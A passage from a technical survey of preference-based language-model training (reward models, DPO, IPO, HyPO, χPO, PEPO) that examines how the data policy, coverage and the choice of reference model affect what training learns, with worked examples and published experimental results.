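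*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the data policy μ, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Fitted win rates rise with the score, so the model ranks responses by their average win rate against μ.

If μ writes a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a's average win rate is

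0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71

The first term counts a draw between two copies of a as half a win. The same sum gives 0.50 for b and 0.29 for c. The table shows the results for three data policies.

| Data policy (a, b, c) | Average win rates (a, b, c) | Fitted rewards (a, b, c) | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.71, 0.50, 0.29 | 0.93, 0, −0.93 | a, b, c |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.50 | −0.93, 0.93, 0 | b, c, a |
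| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0 | all equal |

When μ mostly produces b, most of the informative comparisons include b. The fit gets "a beats b" and "b beats c" right but gets the rare comparison of a with c wrong. It predicts that response a beats c 87% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. When μ mostly produces c, the rare comparison is between a and b, and the fit gets that one wrong instead. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO would produce response a 65% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

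The rewards can depend on μ even without a cycle. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best Bradley-Terry fit mispredicts the win rate for some pair of responses, another data policy with the same set of possible responses produces different reward gaps. The proof takes a mispredicted pair, y and y′, and makes y′ more common in the data. This changes y's true average win rate and the one the old fit predicts by different amounts, so the two no longer match and the rewards have to change.

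#### Averaging the labels of people who disagree

The averaged labels can form a cycle even when each annotator is perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. One ranks the responses a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. A randomly chosen person then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability ⅔.

The data policy μ then determines whose ranking the reward model learns, even if the developer surveys the same people each time and their preferences don't change. If μ mostly generates b, the fitted ranking is a, b, c, which is the first person's. If it mostly generates c, the fitted ranking is b, c, a, which is the second person's. If it mostly generates a, the fitted ranking is the third person's.

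The stronger cycle at 0.8 would require some annotators to be inconsistent themselves, because averaging consistent rankings cannot produce it. Any consistent ranking matches at most two of the three steps, so the three averaged probabilities can add up to at most 2, but a cycle at 0.8 needs them to add up to 2.4. The ⅔ cycle gives the same rankings as the table but with smaller reward gaps, about 0.48 instead of 0.93.

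Disagreement can also violate Bradley-Terry without producing a cycle. Suppose half of the annotators pick at random, and the other half follow Bradley-Terry with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for A, B and C. On average, B beats A 69% of the time and C beats B 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry would then imply that C beats A 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. The fitted rewards rank the responses C, B, A under every data policy that includes all three, because C does better than B, and B better than A, against any opponent. But the size of the gaps between the fitted rewards depends on μ, so μ also affects how far training moves the policy at a given β.

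### IPO includes the data policy in its target

For reward modelling and DPO, dependence on μ is a side effect of a failed premise. For IPO it is part of the definition. Azar and colleagues define the score of a response as its average chance of beating a draw from μ:

p\*(y ≻ μ) = average of p\*(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ sampled from μ

IPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(p\*(y ≻ μ)/β), where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. In the cyclic example, the values of p\*(y ≻ μ) for a, b and c are the average win rates in the table. They are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29 if μ mostly produces b, and 0.29, 0.71 and 0.50 if it mostly produces c. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO would produce response a 88% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

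IPO ranks the responses just as the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards do, since both rankings follow the average win rates. But when Bradley-Terry holds, reward modelling and DPO recover the same reward gaps for any μ, while the gaps between IPO scores depend on μ. Suppose we add a nearly useless response D, with a reward of −5, to B and C from the sleep example, which have rewards of 1 and 2. If μ writes B and C half the time each, their IPO scores differ by 0.23. If μ writes D 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, both B and C beat almost every opponent, and their scores differ by only 0.006, even though their rewards still differ by 1.

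Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants. IPO trains a policy to beat μ, which is a sensible goal if μ is the model already in use. But if μ is a pool of much weaker models, almost any decent response beats it, and IPO rewards an excellent response little more than a good one.

The practical version of IPO also needs the two responses in a pair to be independent samples from μ. A dataset contains only single labels, not p\*(y ≻ μ), and the proof that single labels can replace it relies on the symmetry between the two samples. The usual way of building pairs from UltraFeedback breaks that symmetry.

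### Models that compare two responses directly

Munos and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by replacing single scores with pairwise preferences. A reward model implicitly rates one response against the responses in its training data. A pairwise preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best estimate for a pair is p\*(y ≻ y′), however often that pair appeared. In the cyclic example, a preference model would learn the three values of 0.8 from any μ that produces all three pairs.

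There is then no score to maximise, so their method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle, that policy produces a, b and c each a third of the time. This policy does not depend on μ, unlike the best response to a fixed μ.

They add that with a finite dataset or an imperfect model, the learned preferences may still depend on the data distribution, because estimates are better where there is more data. A preference model also has more to learn than a reward model. For 1,000 responses, a reward model has to learn 999 independent reward gaps, while a preference model has to learn 499,500 pairwise probabilities. In practice, the network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the pairs, and the source of the data affects which pairs those are. Munos and colleagues justify adding a KL penalty partly on the grounds that the preference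 model may be more accurate on responses like those from the policy that generated its training data.

So a preference model removes the dependence that comes from forcing preferences into a single score, but it still needs relevant data. Their experiments do not test this advantage directly. On a summarisation task, one version of their method beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. They say they meant to illustrate the method, not prove it superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because one side uses a preference model and the other a reward model.

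### When the label depends on the policy behind the action

All the arguments so far assume that a label depends only on the two items compared. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, question this for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. An annotator watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. Cho and colleagues model the choice as depending on regret, which measures how much worse the policy that acted is expected to do than the best possible policy. For an action a in situation s, the score is

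−regret = Q^π(s,a) − V^π\*(s)

Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following π, the behaviour policy that produced the segment. V^π\*(s) is the expected total reward if the optimal policy acts from s onwards. The same action can therefore score differently depending on which policy follows it, because a weak policy may fail to exploit a good first action that a strong one would build on.

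If the dataset doesn't record the behaviour policy, a learner can misinterpret the preference labels. In the paper's illustration, which of two situations looks better depends on whether the optimal policy or a weaker one continues from it. Without policy labels, the learner treats all the data as coming from the optimal policy, so the outcomes appear contradictory. It then attributes the contradiction to randomness in the environment, when the cause is a difference in skill between the policies. Cho and colleagues call this "likelihood mismatch".

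Their method attaches the behaviour policy to each segment. The negative regret then becomes, up to terms that do not affect the comparison,

α · [log π\*(a|s) − (expected future divergence of π from π\*)]

where α sets how much the framework rewards randomness in the policy. The second term corrects for how differently the behaviour policy will act later. Cho and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using offline datasets from one type of policy and from a mixture of policies. They report significant improvements in offline learning and say that the method also works online.

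The result does not carry over to ordinary comparisons of complete chatbot responses. In these comparisons, the whole response is one action and nothing follows it, so the future-divergence term is zero. The score then no longer contains the behaviour policy, and recording which model wrote the response adds no information beyond the text itself. Cho and colleagues draw a similar contrast in their introduction, saying that DPO's assumptions fit language-model training better than they fit control tasks because language-model training is deterministic.

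The argument could matter for language models in settings that more closely resemble control tasks. If an annotator compares two opening steps by a coding agent and judges them by where they are likely to lead, the answer depends on which model will take the remaining steps, because a step that suits a strong model might be a poor choice for a weak one. The same goes for a reply mid-conversation if annotators judge it by how well the rest of the conversation will go. The MetaWorld experiments do not show how large this effect is for language models. The exact correction would also require the behaviour policy's probabilities, which developers often cannot get for other companies' models.

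## Responses the comparisons do not cover

Annotators' labels are direct evidence only about the responses they compared. A language model can write far more responses than any dataset contains, so training also changes the probability of responses that nobody has judged. The theory of coverage is about how much damage this can do. The main disagreement is over whether the coverage ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) must be small for all policies, for those near the starting model, or only for the best one.

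### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues define global coverage by the condition

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

The reference policy is in the denominator because μ = π_ref in all the theorems. "Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the condition requires π_ref to give each response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. For the sleep prompt, the SFT model's rarest response is C, with a probability of 0.2, so C_glo = 5.

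A real language model can't come close to this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. C_glo is finite but at least 10⁵⁰⁰.

Local coverage, or KL-ball coverage, makes the same demand only of policies near the reference:

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C(ε) for every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

where the KL divergence is an average over prompts. In the sleep example, a policy with a budget of 0.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) can raise C to about 48%, so C(0.2) is about 2.4.

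The budget limits common responses much more than rare ones. The same 0.2 nats would let a policy raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to about 2.2%, a ratio of 22,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially with ε, so local coverage is useful only if C(ε) is reasonably small as well as finite.

### A response that DPO never sees

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al.) gives a counterexample with no prompt, three responses and one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

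| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained policy gives y₁ and y₂ the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A policy that never gives y₂ therefore has zero loss whether it gives y₁ every time or only 10% of the time, and the loss does not depend on which responses make up the other 90%.

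PPO cannot reach the second policy, because PPO's optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

They also ran a small simulation with eight prompts, eight responses and comparisons for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated uncovered responses too, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting the error. (Their experiments with language models point the same way: DPO did better when the model's outputs were closer to the data.)

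The counterexample is extreme because a single label with no disagreement implies an infinite reward gap, and because it gives a response a probability of exactly zero, which no language model does. It also shows only that a bad policy can minimise the loss, not that training would lead to it. If each response has its own softmax score, y₃'s score starts at minus infinity and gradient steps never change it.

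### What Song and colleagues prove

Song and colleagues remove the first of these weaknesses. They assume bounded true rewards, and they assume that DPO has learned them well wherever there is data. With r̂ for DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_dpo/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, the assumption is

average of (r̂(x,y) − r\*(x,y))² over responses y sampled from π_ref ≤ ε_dpo

Even so, whenever global coverage fails, some policy satisfies this condition and has an objective value of minus infinity. The proof again uses three responses, with π_ref(y₃) = 0. The implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε_dpo, so the policy gives each of them its optimal probability times e^(−√ε_dpo/β). These probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder goes to y₃. With √ε_dpo = 0.1, the remainder is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Since π_ref never produces y₃, the KL penalty is infinite.

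More labels would not help. Both implicit rewards are off by the same amount, so their difference is correct and the DPO loss is already at its minimum. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. With a real model, the increase in KL divergence would be finite. If π_ref(y₃) were 10⁻²⁰, moving 9.5% of the probability to y₃ would add about 4 nats.

When global coverage does hold, DPO has a guarantee:

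J(π\*) − J(π_dpo) = O(C_glo √ε_dpo)

The O(·) hides a constant that does not depend on the data. The proof has three steps:

1. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. So DPO's shortfall on the true objective is at most the average error r̂ makes when it compares a response from π\* with one from π_dpo.
2. An average error is never larger than the root of the average squared error.
3. The squared error is known to be small only for responses from π_ref. Replacing π\* and π_dpo with π_ref multiplies it by at most C_glo each time, and the square root turns C_glo² into C_glo.

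Online RLHF can do with local coverage because its policy provably stays inside a KL ball. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′. The optimal policy for those scores is π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, so

KL(π_rlhf ‖ π_ref) = (average of r̂ under π_rlhf)/β − log Z

By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r̂ under π_ref divided by β. The two averages differ by at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. The optimal policy lies in a similar ball, because the true rewards are bounded as well. The three steps above then go through with the local constant:

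J(π\*) − J(π_rlhf) = O(C(2R′/β) √ε_reward)

where ε_reward is the reward model's average squared error under π_ref.

This constant is never larger than C_glo, but it needn't be small. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 20 nats, so it can include a policy that always gives a response π_ref produces once in 500 million attempts.

Part of the separation also comes from the theorems' assumptions, because the RLHF theorem requires bounded reward scores while nothing bounds DPO's log-ratios. Song and colleagues defend this on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, but they concede that an unbounded reward model would break RLHF in the same way. They show that local coverage is sufficient for RLHF, but not that it is necessary. Experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* also suggest that coverage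 does not fully explain why online methods tend to do better.

### Near the reference policy but far from the data

Both theorems measure the reward error under π_ref. When other models wrote the responses, a low error on the dataset means a low error under μ, and the ratio that matters is

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) × (π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x))

The KL penalty limits only the first factor. The developer's choice of dataset and starting model fixes the second, which can already be huge before training begins.

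The following example is an original illustration and does not come from any of the papers. A reference policy gives three responses the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The comparisons cover only the first two. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the reward model has learned 1, 0 and 2. It is exactly right about every response in the data and badly wrong about the one that is missing. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the learned rewards is as follows:

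| Policy | Probabilities | KL from π_ref | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Optimal for the learned rewards | 0.20, 0.07, 0.73 | 0.25 | −0.53 |
| Optimal for the true rewards | 0.65, 0.24, 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Training has made the model much worse, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.25 nats. The good policy is further from the reference than the bad one, so a developer watching the KL divergence would have no reason for alarm. Raising β reduces the damage, but even at β = 10 the true reward is −0.14, which is lower than before training.

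The reference policy covers every response here, since no policy can give a response more than 3.33 times the probability the reference policy gives it. But the data policy never generates the third response, so a policy can stay near the reference policy and still be far from the data.

Even a little data on the third response would help. If μ had written it once in a thousand attempts, about 20 of 10,000 comparisons would include it. Those 20 would give an estimate of its reward with a standard error of about 0.6, making an overestimate of 3 very unlikely. When responses are long, though, far too many are uncovered for a few samples to correct the reward estimates for all of them.

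DPO is sometimes safer than RLHF in this situation. On the same data, DPO trains the model only to make the first response e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. If each response has its own softmax score and training takes plain gradient steps, the third response's score does not change, its probability falls to 0.37, and the true reward rises to 0.09. DPO does better here because it has no separate reward model to overrate the third response. With a different parameterisation or optimiser, DPO could give the third response almost any probability.

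### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss can fall when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.30 to 0.20 and that of the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.05. At β = 1, the loss on this record falls from 0.69 to 0.32, while 0.25 of the total probability moves to responses outside the pair. Researchers sometimes call this "likelihood displacement".

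How training on comparisons affects responses outside them depends on how the model generalises. With a single pair and a separate softmax score for each response, a gradient step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred response always becomes more probable. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update that separates two of them also changes the scores of others, and some of those scores can rise faster than the preferred response's.

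Song and colleagues use a linear example to show that raising the probability of a response missing from the data can be desirable. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The data contains only the first two. The published example uses reward weights of 10 and 1, which don't support the argument because they make the first response the best, so DPO would raise the probability of a response in the data. Swapping the weights fixes this, since the rewards become 1, 5.5 and 10 and the best response is the one missing from the data.

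Annotators then prefer the second response to the first. Since rewards are linear in the features, this comparison shows that more of the second feature is better, and the third response has the most of it. At β = 1, DPO lowers the probability of the first response from 33% to about 0.01% and that of the second to 1.1%, while raising that of the third, which no annotator has seen, to 98.9%. Both compared responses lose probability because the third is better.

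A larger simulation gave the same pattern. It had 100 responses with 16 features each, and its data consisted of 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose.

This works because of the features. Song and colleagues repeated the simulation with 500 unrelated responses and comparisons among only half of them. The average probability of the uncovered half rose during DPO training, even though the data contained no information about their quality. The loss allows this rise but doesn't require it. If all responses have separate softmax scores that start equal, plain gradient steps can only reduce the total probability of the uncovered ones. Whether the probability rises therefore depends on the optimiser and the parametrisation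 as well as the loss.

A model can also generalise badly by taking a real pattern too far. Suppose annotators compare the dismissive one-liner with the sentence on bedtimes, and the model learns that longer answers are better. This helps if it leads the model to write the structured plan. If it leads to four pages of padding instead, both compared responses lose probability to something worse. The training curves could look the same in both cases, so a developer has to sample from the trained model and judge the responses to tell which has happened.

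### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose a repair that follows from their proof. RLHF needs only local coverage because its policy stays within 2R′/β nats of the reference, so DPO would get the same guarantee if something kept it within that distance. In principle one could discard every policy outside the ball and run DPO on the rest. That is impossible for a language model, so their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a penalty instead. Each update works like this:

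1. Take a batch of comparisons from the fixed dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy. Nobody labels them.
3. Compute log(π_θ/π_ref) for each new response. The average estimates KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times that KL divergence.

The comparisons can be old, but the penalty is computed on responses sampled from the model at the current training step. It therefore also applies to responses that are not in the dataset, as it does in PPO.

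Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the Reddit summarisation data with two sizes of Pythia, averaging three runs for each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

At both model sizes, HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model, which fits the theory. The 2.8B model's KL divergence also grew less under HyPO than under DPO over five passes through the data. These results show that DPO benefits from the extra penalty. But a divergence of 49 nats is not small, so they do not show that the final policy lies where the coverage constant is small.

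On the chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7%, about two points above DPO. Its MT-Bench score of 8.09 was close to the starting model's, whereas DPO lowered that score. The HyPO run also penalised long responses, so the KL penalty may not explain all of its advantage over DPO.

HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but it needs sampling during training, which increased the time for one pass through the chat data from 3 hours to 18 on the same eight processors. On summarisation, its win rate remained below published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

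HyPO also inherits the assumption about μ, since its penalty measures distance from π_ref. In the three-response illustration, if λ is small enough that the policy still fits the comparisons exactly, HyPO picks the policy closest to π_ref among those that fit. That policy gives the third response, the worst of the three, a probability of 0.43. This is far below the 0.73 that the faulty reward model produced, but still slightly higher than before training, because the penalty pulls the policy towards π_ref, which favours that response.

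### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is simply too weak. Their concern is over-optimization, in which a policy keeps improving by the measure used in training while its true quality stalls or falls. They want a method that competes with any policy the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. This requires only single-policy coverage, which they measure by

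C^π = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses y sampled from π

For the optimal policy in the sleep example, C^π is about 1.75.

The same quantity shows how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √(C^π × average squared error under π_ref)

A penalty on C^π therefore limits how far a policy moves toward responses whose rewards are unreliable. C^π equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref, which is why the method is called χPO.

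χPO modifies DPO by replacing the term β log z, where z = π/π_ref, with β(z + log z), and by clipping the difference in this term between the two responses to a fixed range. Doubling a response's ratio z from 10 to 20 adds 0.69β to its implicit reward under DPO and 10.69β under χPO, so the policy can express a given preference with less extreme ratios. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the optimal policy's ratios can reach the order of exp(R_max/β) with a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R_max/β with χPO's penalty. For R_max = 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 500 million and 21.

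With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, Huang and colleagues prove that the policy's average reward falls short of any comparison policy π by at most a constant times

V_max e^(2R_max) √(C^π log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Here V_max bounds the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies in the model family, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C^π concerns only the comparison policy, whereas the corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the family.

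The guarantee requires that the policy family contain the optimal policy for χPO's penalty and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The best β depends on C^π, which the developer doesn't know, and a default β gives a bound that grows with C^π instead of its square root. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, and their alternative needs a stronger form of coverage.

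A simpler fix, supplementing DPO with an SFT loss on responses from the reference policy, is also ruled out. Its guarantee requires a convex family of policies, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity, and language models of a fixed architecture do not form a convex family.

χPO uses the reference version of the assumption, μ = π_ref. The proof needs this because the ratio z measures unreliability only if π_ref is where the data came from. The three-response illustration shows the effect. Take the same faulty rewards, and replace the KL penalty with β times C^π, at β = 1. The optimal policy becomes 0.285, 0.135 and 0.58, with a true reward of −0.30. That improves on −0.53 but is still worse than no training, because a response common under π_ref looks reliable even though no annotator saw it.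 If the penalty used μ in the denominator, the third response would have an infinite cost. With equal amounts of the first two in the data, the policy would be 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and the true reward 0.63.

Measuring distance from the data policy would fix the problem in this case. But developers usually can't do this for a dataset like UltraFeedback, because some of the responses came from proprietary models whose probabilities are not available.

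### PEPO: disagreement in place of the data policy

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, February 2026) proposes PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), a method meant to work without those probabilities. The idea is that models trained on separate parts of the data should agree about well-covered responses and disagree about poorly covered ones, so their disagreement can be used in place of the missing μ.

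PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each, with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. The policies share one frozen base model and differ only in small sets of added weights called adapters, so the ensemble needs little more memory than a single model. To combine the policies, PEPO first puts their implicit rewards on a common scale. It then gives each response the lowest of the L rescaled probabilities and normalises the result, so a high probability from one policy can't make a response likely if another policy gives it a low one.

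Normalising over all possible texts is impossible, so PEPO draws a response from one ensemble member and accepts or rejects it based on how low a probability the others assign it. This takes more draws when the members have little in common. If the lowest rescaled probabilities add up to 0.5, ten draws are enough for a 99% chance of an accepted response. If they add up to 0.01, it takes about 460 draws.

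The guarantee resembles χPO's, but it has the true data policy in the denominator of the coverage ratio, and PEPO never has to compute that ratio. The drawback is that Barla and colleagues prove it only for the tabular case, a finite list of prompts and responses with a separate probability for each. For N comparisons, the bound on the shortfall contains

√(C\* e^(R_max) |X| |A|² / N)

where C\* is the single-policy coverage of the comparison policy, |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of responses. This is informative for three responses and useless for the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The theory also asks for a larger ensemble than the experiments used. For a single prompt with three responses and a 5% chance of failure, it asks for 19 members. The language-model experiments worked best with two or three, since each extra member leaves less data for the others.

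Barla and colleagues isolated the role of the data policy, μ, in a simulation with three possible actions. μ chose the best action 93% of the time. When the reference policy, π_ref, equalled μ, χPO and PEPO both outperformed DPO. They then kept μ the same but used a π_ref that chose a poor action 99.95% of the time. χPO failed because the best action was rare under π_ref, so χPO treated it as unreliable. PEPO still found the best action. This mismatch is far more extreme than one would expect between two decent language models, but χPO failed in the way the theory predicts.

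The experiments also include language models trained on UltraFeedback, where μ and π_ref certainly differ. The table gives win rates against each initial model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch.

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (SFT) | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined, while PEPO levelled off. These results favour PEPO but don't show that its handling of μ is the reason, because combining several models might help by itself. A direct test would repeat the comparison on responses sampled from π_ref, where χPO's guarantee applies. The large experiments also combined the models one token at a time, which is faster than the accept-or-reject procedure but only approximates the policy in the theorem.

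Agreement among PEPO's ensemble members isn't always evidence that they are right. They all start from the same base model, so if no subset of the data contains a certain kind of response, they may all misjudge it in the same way. PEPO can detect conflict among a few comparisons more easily than a complete lack of comparisons.

PEPO also produces several adapters and a procedure for sampling from them, rather than a single set of weights. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend using it as the last stage of training, since a later stage would have no single checkpoint to start from.

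## Experiments comparing a model's own responses with other models' responses

A clean test of the assumption would train several copies of a model from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, labeller, loss and number of comparisons, and vary only which model wrote the responses. Most of the best-known experiments, which date from 2024, also changed something else. Several compared a model's fresh samples with its older ones, which is weak evidence about responses from an unrelated model.

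### Safety training on a fixed dataset

In their comparison of DPO with PPO, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They merged the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model had learned to follow instructions by training on Alpaca, a different public dataset, so they expected its responses to differ from those in SafeRLHF.

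The scores in the table come from evaluation models that were not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model that SafeRLHF's developers released.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-tuned model, no preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
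| Same, dropping pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also dropping pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own samples, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own samples, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca-tuned model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller mismatch between model and data. But fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly. They report a safety rate of 52.1% for an SFT model but don't specify which one. If it is the one fine-tuned on safe responses, 10.5 of the 16.4 points were there before DPO started. DPO would then have added 19.7 points to the model closer to the data and 13.8 to the more distant one, a difference of only 5.9 points.

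The first round on the model's own samples comes closest to a direct test. It starts from the same fine-tuned model as the 71.8% run and reaches 86.7%. But the labeller also changed, because a learned reward model ranked the new responses. A reward model applies one standard, while the dataset's labels contain noise and conflicts, so cleaner labels may explain part of the gain. Each later round also added training and reset the reference policy.

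Dropping the pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised the safety rate to 95.8% without adding any responses. For safety, selecting pairs by their labels mattered at least as much as one round of the model's own samples. Both changes left the model less helpful than the unfiltered run did.

PPO reached 99.5% from the Alpaca-tuned model, although its reward model learned from the same kind of comparisons that DPO handled badly. So those comparisons were good enough to train a reward model, even though the policy hadn't written them. PPO still depends on what the comparisons contain. On Anthropic's HH data, using only one helpfulness subset lowered PPO's score under a separate reward model from 0.718 to 0.602, and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. (The subset is also smaller, so the drop combines narrower data with less data.)

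The HH experiments also show how much the benefit of running DPO on the model's own samples, instead of on the dataset, depends on the judge. On one automated score, Llama-2-7B got 0.532 after SFT, 0.611 after DPO on the dataset, 0.678 after DPO on its own samples and 0.718 after PPO. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 100 test queries with the SFT model's answers, DPO on the dataset won 53% of comparisons and DPO on the model's own samples won 54%.

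### Coding tasks

Xu and colleagues tested how the choice of reference model affects CodeLlama-13B's performance on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. After DPO training, the model solved 0.24% of problems within five attempts when the reference was the pretrained model, and 12.8% when it was an SFT model, which is closer to the preference data. The same change raised the PPO result only from 13.8% to 15.1%. They conclude that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the model and the data.

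The SFT model is also better at programming, so the swap changed skill as well as distance from the data. Weighting the paper's scores for the three difficulty levels 1:3:1 reproduces the 15.1% for PPO, and the same weights give a rough estimate of about 12.7% for the SFT model before any preference training. DPO from the SFT model ended at almost exactly that score, so the closer reference prevented a collapse but didn't improve performance.

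Using the model's own samples did not solve the problem either. For their main APPS runs, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the model and labelled them with the test cases. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset. The labels were nearly perfect, but the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 34.2% of introductory problems after this training, compared with 38.6% after SFT alone and 44.4% after PPO.

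The result was starker on CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, where the score is the share of problems solved when ten of 1,000 programs go forward for hidden tests. SFT scored 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. DPO scored 0.0% when trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs and 3.2% when trained on the model's own samples. Using the model's samples recovered 3.2 of the 15.2 points that DPO had lost relative to SFT.

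The difference between DPO and PPO does not measure the effect of the responses' source either, because PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score, before Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model change slowly.

Later work doesn't support the conclusion that DPO generally fails at programming. Matrenok and colleagues report that applying DPO to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received Tülu 3's supervised training raised the average share of test cases it passed on LeetCode problems from 20.9% to 30.2%.

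### One loss with fixed or fresh samples

DPO and PPO differ in their losses as well as their data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Yunhao Tang and ten colleagues at Google DeepMind, removed that difference by using the IPO loss throughout. The experiment worked like this:

1. The team took four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena.
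2. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. From then on it stood in for human judgement.
3. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter T5 policy trained on the relabelled pairs.
4. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size first learned from those same pairs. The policy then sampled pairs of responses at each step, the proxy picked the winners, and the policy updated on them.
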